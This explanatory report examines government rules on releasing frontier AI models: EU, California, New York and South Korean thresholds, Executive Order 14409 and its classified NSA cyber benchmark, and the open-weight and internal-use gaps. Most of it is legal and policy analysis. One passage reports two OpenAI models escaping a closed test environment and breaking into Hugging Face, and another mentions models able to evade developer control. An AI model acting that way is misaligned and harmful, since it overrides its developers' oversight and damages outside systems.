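# Government rules on releasing the most capable AI models: which models they cover and whether they bind

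## What makes a government rule on AI release binding

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have begun to set conditions on when developers may release such models, and to whom. Some of these conditions are laws backed by fines, while others are requests that a company may decline. A rule is binding if a court or agency can enforce it against a developer, with a penalty or an order for breach. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the June order), which asks developers to give the government early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. The June order was not binding, but within ten days a federal order under export law, which was binding, had taken two of Anthropic's models offline.

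The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI (AI that can perform many kinds of task). A model that fits this description now will stop fitting it as newer models overtake it. Because a changing description is hard to enforce, lawmakers use fixed tests instead, such as the amount of computation used in training, and each law draws the line in a different place.

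### From internal use to published weights

A rule that applies only once a model is released, meaning made available outside the company that developed it, does not cover internal use before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal use as making a system available only within the developing organisation. At this stage, the model is already writing company code or helping to build its successor. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give the model permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to start training runs. Outsiders see almost none of this because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers testing the product.

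The next audience is often a group of trusted partners, organisations that get access before the public does or on better terms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes a commercial example, in which the company offers one underlying model under two names. Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. The group of partners can also be large. At one point Anthropic extended its partner programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. A rule about "releasing a model" therefore has to specify which version and which audience it covers.

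Public access comes through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. In both cases the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards quickly, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, so a government can shut the model down by ordering one company to do it.

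A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it independently. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual users, but a motivated person can still find a stored or rehosted copy. Users can also retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. If the developer later discovers a flaw, the fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

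Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that has itself published open models, so the point does not come only from opponents of open release. They also list benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny and the ability to keep sensitive data on local machines. They add that the risk of misuse is for now concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain.

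Developers do not always choose when a model's weights become public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) contrasts two early attempts at gradual release. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A fine after publication may punish the developer and deter others, but it does not remove the copies people already have, so a rule that aims to prevent harm has to take effect before the weights are public.

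### Legal instruments, from statute to guidance

Governments and companies set release conditions through seven main instruments. These instruments differ in how directly a court or agency can enforce them against a developer.

A statute is the strongest kind of government rule. In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures enact statutes. A European Union regulation, such as the AI Act, has comparable force across the member countries. A statute binds everyone it covers and specifies the consequence of a breach, commonly a fine or a court order. However, courts strike down statutes that conflict with the U.S. Constitution, and a valid federal statute can displace state law (preemption).

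Agencies can make regulations where a statute gives them the power. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that a valid rule of this kind binds "to the same extent as a congressional statute". An agency must normally publish a proposal, typically take comments for at least 30 days, answer them, publish the final rule and wait 30 days before it takes effect. Exceptions include military and foreign affairs functions. A company that breaks the rule faces the penalties in the underlying statute. A company can also sue, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory power, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step.

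An order to a single company is narrower than a general rule and much quicker to issue. One example is the is-informed letter, which the US Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that such a letter can cover items that were not controlled at the time, and that the department sent several to chip companies in 2022, before a general rule on exports to China. A competitor that received no letter may keep selling the item, which the lawyer in the article called a competitive problem. But the letter binds its recipient as firmly as a regulation, because a statute, the Export Control Reform Act, sets the penalties for violations. According to the Federal Register (2024), the maximum civil fine was then $364,992 per violation or twice the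 value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The department could also revoke the company's licences or bar it from exporting controlled items.

An executive order from the President binds federal officials, who risk dismissal if they ignore it. How firmly it binds a company depends on the legal power behind it. It can bind a company as firmly as a regulation does if a statute backs it, but otherwise it may bind the company less than an ordinary contract would.

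A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The government can sign one to buy AI services or to get access to models for testing, and the remedy for breach is usually damages or termination. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer. Whether a court would enforce such an agreement depends on its terms.

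A public commitment is weaker still. A company makes it alone or with others, and can usually revise it. Breaking it damages the company's reputation, but costs the company money only if another law, such as the rules against deceiving consumers, makes breaking the promise an offence.

An agency issues guidance to explain how it reads a statute or how it plans to use its discretion. A company that departs from guidance does not break the law merely by doing so, but the agency can often enforce the underlying statute, and companies know this. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes a long debate over whether this amounts to coercion. It also describes two cases in which judges gave some weight to whether the guidance was written as binding, but also looked at its effects. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review Environmental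 Protection Agency guidance on mining permits because it did not compel companies to do anything and state authorities could ignore it. The same court did review the agency's guidance on air-pollution monitoring, despite standard wording that it was not binding, because state authorities had to change permit terms in response and companies had to obtain those permits.

### The reach of an executive order

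Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for members of Congress, explains that an executive order has legal effect only if it draws on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. The Constitution doesn't mention executive orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. Trump's April 2020 order to keep meat and poultry plants operating through the pandemic, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President set priorities among contracts and allocate materials for national defence. Without such authority, an executive order is only an instruction from the President to subordinates.

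The leading case arose from a national strike that the steelworkers' union called in April 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

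In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that President Truman's power to order the seizure of the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. Two statutes allowed the government to take property in some circumstances, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called the procedure in one of them too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had also considered allowing seizures to settle labour disputes in 1947 and rejected the idea. Truman's role as commander in chief did not authorize the order either, because running private mills to prevent a strike was too far removed from commanding troops. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the order required "a presidential policy be executed in a manner prescribed by the President", which amounted to making law, a power that belongs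 to Congress.

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential action by its relation to Congress. The President's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised the action, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Where Congress has been silent, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. The Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Review of Executive Orders* compares the steel case with *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld orders that suspended American lawsuits against Iranian assets. The President could cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for some of his actions and a long record of congressional approval for the rest. Both sets of orders imposed heavy costs on private companies, but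 the cases were decided differently because of what Congress had done beforehand.

Executive orders have two further weaknesses that matter for AI. Private parties can rarely use them in court. In the 1940s, federal judges dismissed several claims for extra pay under a wartime order because the order did not rest on an act of Congress and so was not a law. The next President can also revoke an executive order. Joe Biden signed the main federal order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

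### Text, authority and obedience

Public debate about AI rules tends to conflate three questions: whether the rule is written as binding, whether its issuer has the authority to impose it, and whether developers obey it anyway. The first depends on the rule's text, the second on statutes and case law, and the third on what developers do, which can differ from what the text or the law would predict.

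Truman's order was compulsory on its face but had no lawful authority. The steel companies still obeyed it while they waited for the courts, as businesses normally do when they believe an order is unlawful but cannot risk being wrong.

The June order, by contrast, is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) describes a "voluntary framework" and says the relevant section should not be read as authorising a compulsory licence. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a critical commentary, argues that the President could not lawfully have gone further, since the order invokes no statute and courts would quickly stop a licensing scheme that lacked one. It also warns against dismissing the order as empty, because large developers may join, given that they help to write the rules and benefit from a system that favours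 established firms. This is a prediction about motives, which the order's text cannot confirm. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 analysis of the order raised the opposite risk, that major developers might decline to take part. It also suggested that Congress consider how the forced suspension of an Anthropic model affects the industry's compliance, and companies may indeed respond differently to a voluntary request after the same government has shown it can compel them.

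On paper, the state and European statutes bind developers, and most of the federal measures do not. Kwon and Casper give the dates of those statutes and of the leading federal bill. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the date of Executive Order 14365.

| Regime | Issuer | Date | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Union | In effect 2 August 2025 | Yes |
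| SB 53 | California | Signed 29 September 2025 | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in the US Congress | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Not unless enacted |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025 | Yes, from its effective date |
| Executive Order 14365 | US President | 11 December 2025 | No; directs federal agencies |
| Executive Order 14409 (the June order) | US President | 2 June 2026 | No; directs federal agencies |
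| Export-control order | US Commerce Department | June 2026 | Yes, but only on Anthropic; since lifted |
| Framework for voluntary review under the June order | US federal agencies | August 2026 | No |
| Public commitments | Developers | Various | Not by themselves |

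## How a model comes to be covered

A release rule applies only to the models and developers that fit its definitions. Governments have defined these in five ways: by the computation used in training, the developer's revenue, the model's performance on tests, an official decision about one model, or an order to the developer that names the model. Most regimes combine several of these, and two laws can treat the same model differently. Developers want to know which rules they will face before they spend money on training.

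### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, though the link is loose. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy writes that compute appeals to regulators because it is measurable, developers know it before training begins, and it depends on expensive hardware. De Mooy also criticises the measure, as described below.

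The European Union has the lowest training compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, puts it at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model "with systemic risk" and brings extra duties.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Counting integer operations closes a small loophole, since a developer could otherwise do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers and leave it out of the count. New York copied the definition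 of a frontier model when it amended its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

South Korea also uses 10^26 FLOP, but a system must meet other criteria too. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists three criteria for the law's safety duties on large systems: compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The legal publisher Chambers reported that the law's draft implementing decree required a system to reach the compute figure and also meet criteria published by the science minister. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in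 world*, the technical thresholds would probably cover only a very limited set of advanced models.

President Biden's 2023 order set a US federal compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which applied until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The June order has no compute threshold.

| Regime | Compute line | Other tests for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Above 10^25 | Developer can argue against the presumption; Commission can designate other models |
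| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 | The same revenue test; some link to New York |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology; broad impact on fundamental rights |
| 2023 US order (rescinded) | 10^26 | |
| June order | None | Classified test of cyber capability |

### A worked example

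Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute with a standard rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the word fragments in its training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

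Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares this model with a larger one and a much smaller one.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above the EU line? | Above the California and New York line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
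| Very large | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Small, distilled | 3 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

The first model would be subject to systemic-risk duties in Europe but would not count as a frontier model in California. The second exceeds the compute thresholds in Europe, California and South Korea, although the South Korean duties would also depend on the other criteria.

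The third is a distilled model, which its developer trained on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can pass on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, so a model well under the compute threshold may be more dangerous than its compute suggests. New York's original act covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The amended act dropped that clause, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

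The figure of 3.6 × 10^24 operations also covers only the small model's own training. If the trillion-parameter model in the table had written all 20 trillion tokens of the small model's training text, writing them would have taken roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, at two per parameter per token. A regulator who counted those operations as part of the small model's training would put it over the European threshold.

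### Where the compute count breaks down

The rule of thumb assumes that a model uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into specialised blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the estimate should count only the active parameters, which are those used for any one token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token. With 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate falls from 1.2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^24, which is below every threshold in the table of laws. An outsider who knew only the advertised size would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 20.

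Training also continues after the first long run. Developers fine-tune a model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked. SB 53 counts the computation used for both toward its threshold. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model partway through reinforcement learning. The statute doesn't specify how to count failed attempts or abandoned experiments, which can affect whether a model near the threshold is covered.

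Coverage is less clear when someone else does the later training. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that downloads another firm's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power probably does not meet that definition, even if its changes make the model much better at something harmful.

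The training total excludes computation done when the model is used. A model can work through a problem at length before answering, or try many solutions and keep the best. A hundredfold increase in this computation may let a smaller model solve problems that once needed a larger one, but it does not change the model's legal status.

De Mooy describes compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk". She writes that developers can arrange their training to stay under a compute threshold, that better algorithms make the threshold less effective, and that later training that uses little compute can change what a model does without crossing it.

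Better algorithms also make it hard to know whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. They let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a growing number of dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets carry ordinary models over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger or only the few most advanced ones.

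The EU has debated this since at least 2025. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April 2026 it still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The July text of the Act kept the threshold at 10^25.

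California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only recommend changes, so the figure stays at 10^26 until the legislature amends the statute.

### Revenue

One way to avoid the problems of counting compute is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, "not particular AI models or their uses". Such a rule would still apply to a large company if it changed its training methods or switched to smaller models.

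California's law uses both training compute and revenue to determine a developer's duties. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that total, so a company can't avoid the revenue test by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

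New York's original RAISE Act measured spending instead. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Its definition of a frontier model included a $100 million cost test as well as the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Cooley, the amendments removed the cost test for models and replaced the one for developers with California's revenue figure.

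Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already keep accounts, but it is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train one of the world's strongest models and stay out of the "large" category. A company whose sales jumped from $300 million to $3 billion in a year would also stay out until the following January. The California legislature chose to accept some of this risk. In its findings, it describes sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and concedes that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might then need another law.

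### Capability tests and official designation

A regulator can also test what a model does, but the result depends on the tester's skill as well as the model's. The same model may fail at a hacking task when given a plain prompt and succeed when given software tools, more time and several attempts. Developers also can't be sure of the result until they have paid to train the model.

The AI Act's underlying test is capability, and it uses compute as a proxy. A model below 10^25 FLOP can still be classified as having systemic risk if evaluations show high-impact capabilities. The developer of a model above that threshold can try to show that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The developer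 can include counter-arguments with the notice, but the classification stands if the Commission finds them insufficient.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the types of input and output (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, this power complements the threshold by covering models below it that have equivalent capabilities or impact. It gives officials a good deal of discretion, and the safeguards are modest. The developer can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it designates.

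A government can cover a model even more quickly by naming it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Nobody had to calculate a threshold or argue about a definition, but developers can't plan for such an order.

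### The June order's classified benchmark

The June order directs federal agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order doesn't define that term further, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the decision. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. Read strictly, the text in the Federal Register lets the director decide where the threshold lies. De Mooy reads it as also covering decisions on individual models. That seems the natural way to run the scheme, since developers cannot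 apply a secret threshold themselves.

Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the test. The agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal, and under a general clause at the end, the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer who disagrees with the NSA can argue with officials or stay out of the scheme, but cannot use the order to make them justify their assessment.

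There are reasonable arguments for keeping the test itself secret. If the questions were public, developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold, or train it on the questions, which would make its score meaningless. Realistic hacking tests might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it fears most.

It is less clear whether the rest of the scheme needs to be secret too. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that defenders of the decision not to publish the August framework cited national security and said the document will keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told her that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework,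 arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records.

De Mooy proposes adding a public threshold to the classified tests. She takes the idea from export control, where the government has long published thresholds such as the bit length of encryption keys or the speed of processors while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, officials would publish a compute or capability level and update it as the technology changed. A developer whose model exceeded that level would know to expect a review, and the NSA would then run its classified tests. De Mooy would also have officials publish the categories of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and how the director decides.

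A compute screen would have all the weaknesses of compute thresholds. De Mooy proposes combining it with other triggers, such as significant changes after training, the release of weights and the number of people the model will reach. Officials could also set the screen low and use the classified test to clear the harmless models. This would add work for the agencies and delay developers, but a false alarm at this stage does much less harm than a missed model.

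### What the August framework covers

The August framework was supposed to help developers apply the order's definition. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework would give them a structure for determining whether a model in development was covered. The White House showed the final version to selected companies on 4 August but has not published it, so everything known about its contents comes from people who attended meetings or heard about them.

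According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the document defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The definition seemed likely to exclude companies with less advanced systems.

A month later, the people who had seen the framework were working largely from memory because the White House had not let them scan or photograph it. One of them told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in September that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". Fortune (2026) had already reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which models were included. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed coverage as unresolved.

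If these reports are right, the framework covers "national security risks", a wider category than the order's cyber capability. It would also apply only to closed models, a limit missing from the order, which doesn't mention how a developer plans to distribute a model. No public document explains how the definition fits with the NSA's benchmark.

### Open-weight models

Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). According to Axios, the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models later.

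The main argument for the exemption is that open models are less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that they did not yet match the top American systems, and a framework aimed at the frontier can reasonably start with the models that have reached it. Openness also has the benefits described earlier, and a review could discourage smaller developers from publishing at all.

The exemption is hard to defend as a permanent rule, though. No one can recall published weights, so a review of an open model can prevent harm only if it comes before release. If an open model reached the NSA's cyber threshold, the case for testing it before release would be stronger than for a closed model with the same score.

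The coverage tests in other laws do not distinguish between open and closed models. Article 51 of the AI Act applies the same 10^25 presumption to both. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes offering a model for download at least as well as offering it by subscription.

### Foreign models

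Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the exemption also leaves China's strongest models outside the framework. Including them might have made little difference, because a voluntary review depends on companies that want good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the review "was never going to be the right tool" for two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen.

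The concern is that American closed models now face a review that their Chinese competitors do not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the framework could help Chinese open-source companies. The US government has considered other measures against Chinese models, including an order that would let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also considered using the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special licences to trade in American goods, and issuing an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. All of these would restrict who can use a model in the United States without delaying its release elsewhere.

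The state laws, as written, cover foreign developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, with exceptions for academic research at the state's universities and for a public computing consortium. A Chinese company serving customers in New York could therefore fall under the act, though collecting a fine from a firm with no American assets would be difficult.

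South Korea requires larger foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. According to the International Trade Administration, the duty may apply to a company with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) or an average of a million daily users in Korea. These thresholds are separate from the 10^26 compute test for safety duties.

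### Models used only inside the developer

Under the June order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to give it to other trusted partners. If a company intends to keep a model to itself, that period never starts. The company can still ask whether the model meets the threshold, but the order doesn't specify what should happen next.

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, Mitchell reported. The framework that followed a few weeks later had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios.

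The AI Act has a similar gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". It isn't clear how this exclusion applies to a model that a company never sells but uses every day to write its software. The notification rule suggests that a model can be covered before release, since a developer has to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test, which may happen during training.

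California and New York regulate more of what developers do internally. A developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases one. If it also passes the $500 million revenue test, it must publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use. But it doesn't have to publish a report on a particular model until it deploys that model, and giving the model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A developer can therefore share a model with testers for months before it has to publish anything specific about it.

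### Dangers other than hacking

The order names only cyber capability as grounds for designation. Under its text, a model with ordinary hacking skills would not be a covered frontier model, even if it could guide someone through making a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. The August framework's reference to national security risks might include such models, but without a definition developers cannot be sure. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as encoding human values in models, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

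The gap may be small in practice for the largest general-purpose models, which tend to be good at many things. It is wider for specialised models. A model trained only on biological data might help design a dangerous virus but be useless for hacking, so it would pass the NSA's test. It would probably also escape the California and New York laws, however much compute was used to train it, because their definitions require broad training data and general output.

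Groups of models raise a similar problem. De Mooy points out that dangerous capabilities increasingly come from several models working together, sharing memory and using software tools. A company could build such a system from models that each fall below every threshold. All the laws described here apply to single models or to the firms that train them, but the company that assembles the system may not have trained any of its models.

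## What Executive Order 14409 asks and whom it binds

The June order has five sections, and only section 3 deals with the release of AI models. Section 2 mostly concerns the government's own computers. It gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks and to form a clearinghouse where officials and companies can coordinate finding and patching software flaws. Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under fraud and hacking statutes that already applied to everyone. The order uses the word "binding" only once, in a passage about security directives to civilian federal agencies.

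### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the scheme. They were the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency).

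They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce. Commerce therefore has only an advisory role, although it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government.

Clause (a) provides for the NSA's classified test. Clause (b) directs the officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under that framework, developers should be able to ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government early access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose which outside organisations get access next.

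The government may have access to a model for "up to 30 days". The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet its terms. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mainly protect the developer, since the government receives the model.

Clause (b) doesn't require officials to reach a verdict, and it doesn't require the developer to wait for one or to fix problems found in testing.

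### When the 30 days run

News reports often place the 30 days just before a model's public release. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that laboratories have up to 30 days to submit models before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also mentioned only the public release in its summary.

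The order counts back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the public release. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported this correctly on the day Trump signed the order. The mistaken version, which counts from public release, may have started with the White House. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a White House fact sheet for it.

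The difference affects who sees the model first. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government's 30 days would start on 1 September. On the mistaken reading, they would start on 2 October, the day after the banks and utilities got the model.

The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days after the government first gets access. It also doesn't specify how to count the 30 days if a developer releases a model to the public without a partner stage.

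### Choosing the trusted partners

A developer normally decides for itself who gets early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The June order asks developers to share that decision with the government. Its stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A model good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so giving it to defenders first lets them patch their systems before attackers can use it. Section 2 gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that should get help accessing such tools.

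The order asks developers and officials to "collaborate" on choosing partners. It provides no criteria for the choice and doesn't specify who decides if they disagree.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an official index of documents that the government refused to release. The index lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, sent between 25 June and 17 September 2026, that identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. In these cases, it seems that developers proposed customers and officials approved them. The first message went out five weeks before the deadline for the framework.

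### The disclaimer in section 3(c)

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. An agency therefore cannot use section 3 as its legal basis for blocking a launch. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House went further and denied conducting any AI model oversight, on the grounds that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

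The disclaimer governs only how section 3 is interpreted. It does not forbid an agency from restricting a model under another law.

### What section 5 preserves

The June order gives agencies no new power to stop a release, but Section 5 includes a provision, common in executive orders, that preserves any authority the law already grants them. This includes the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

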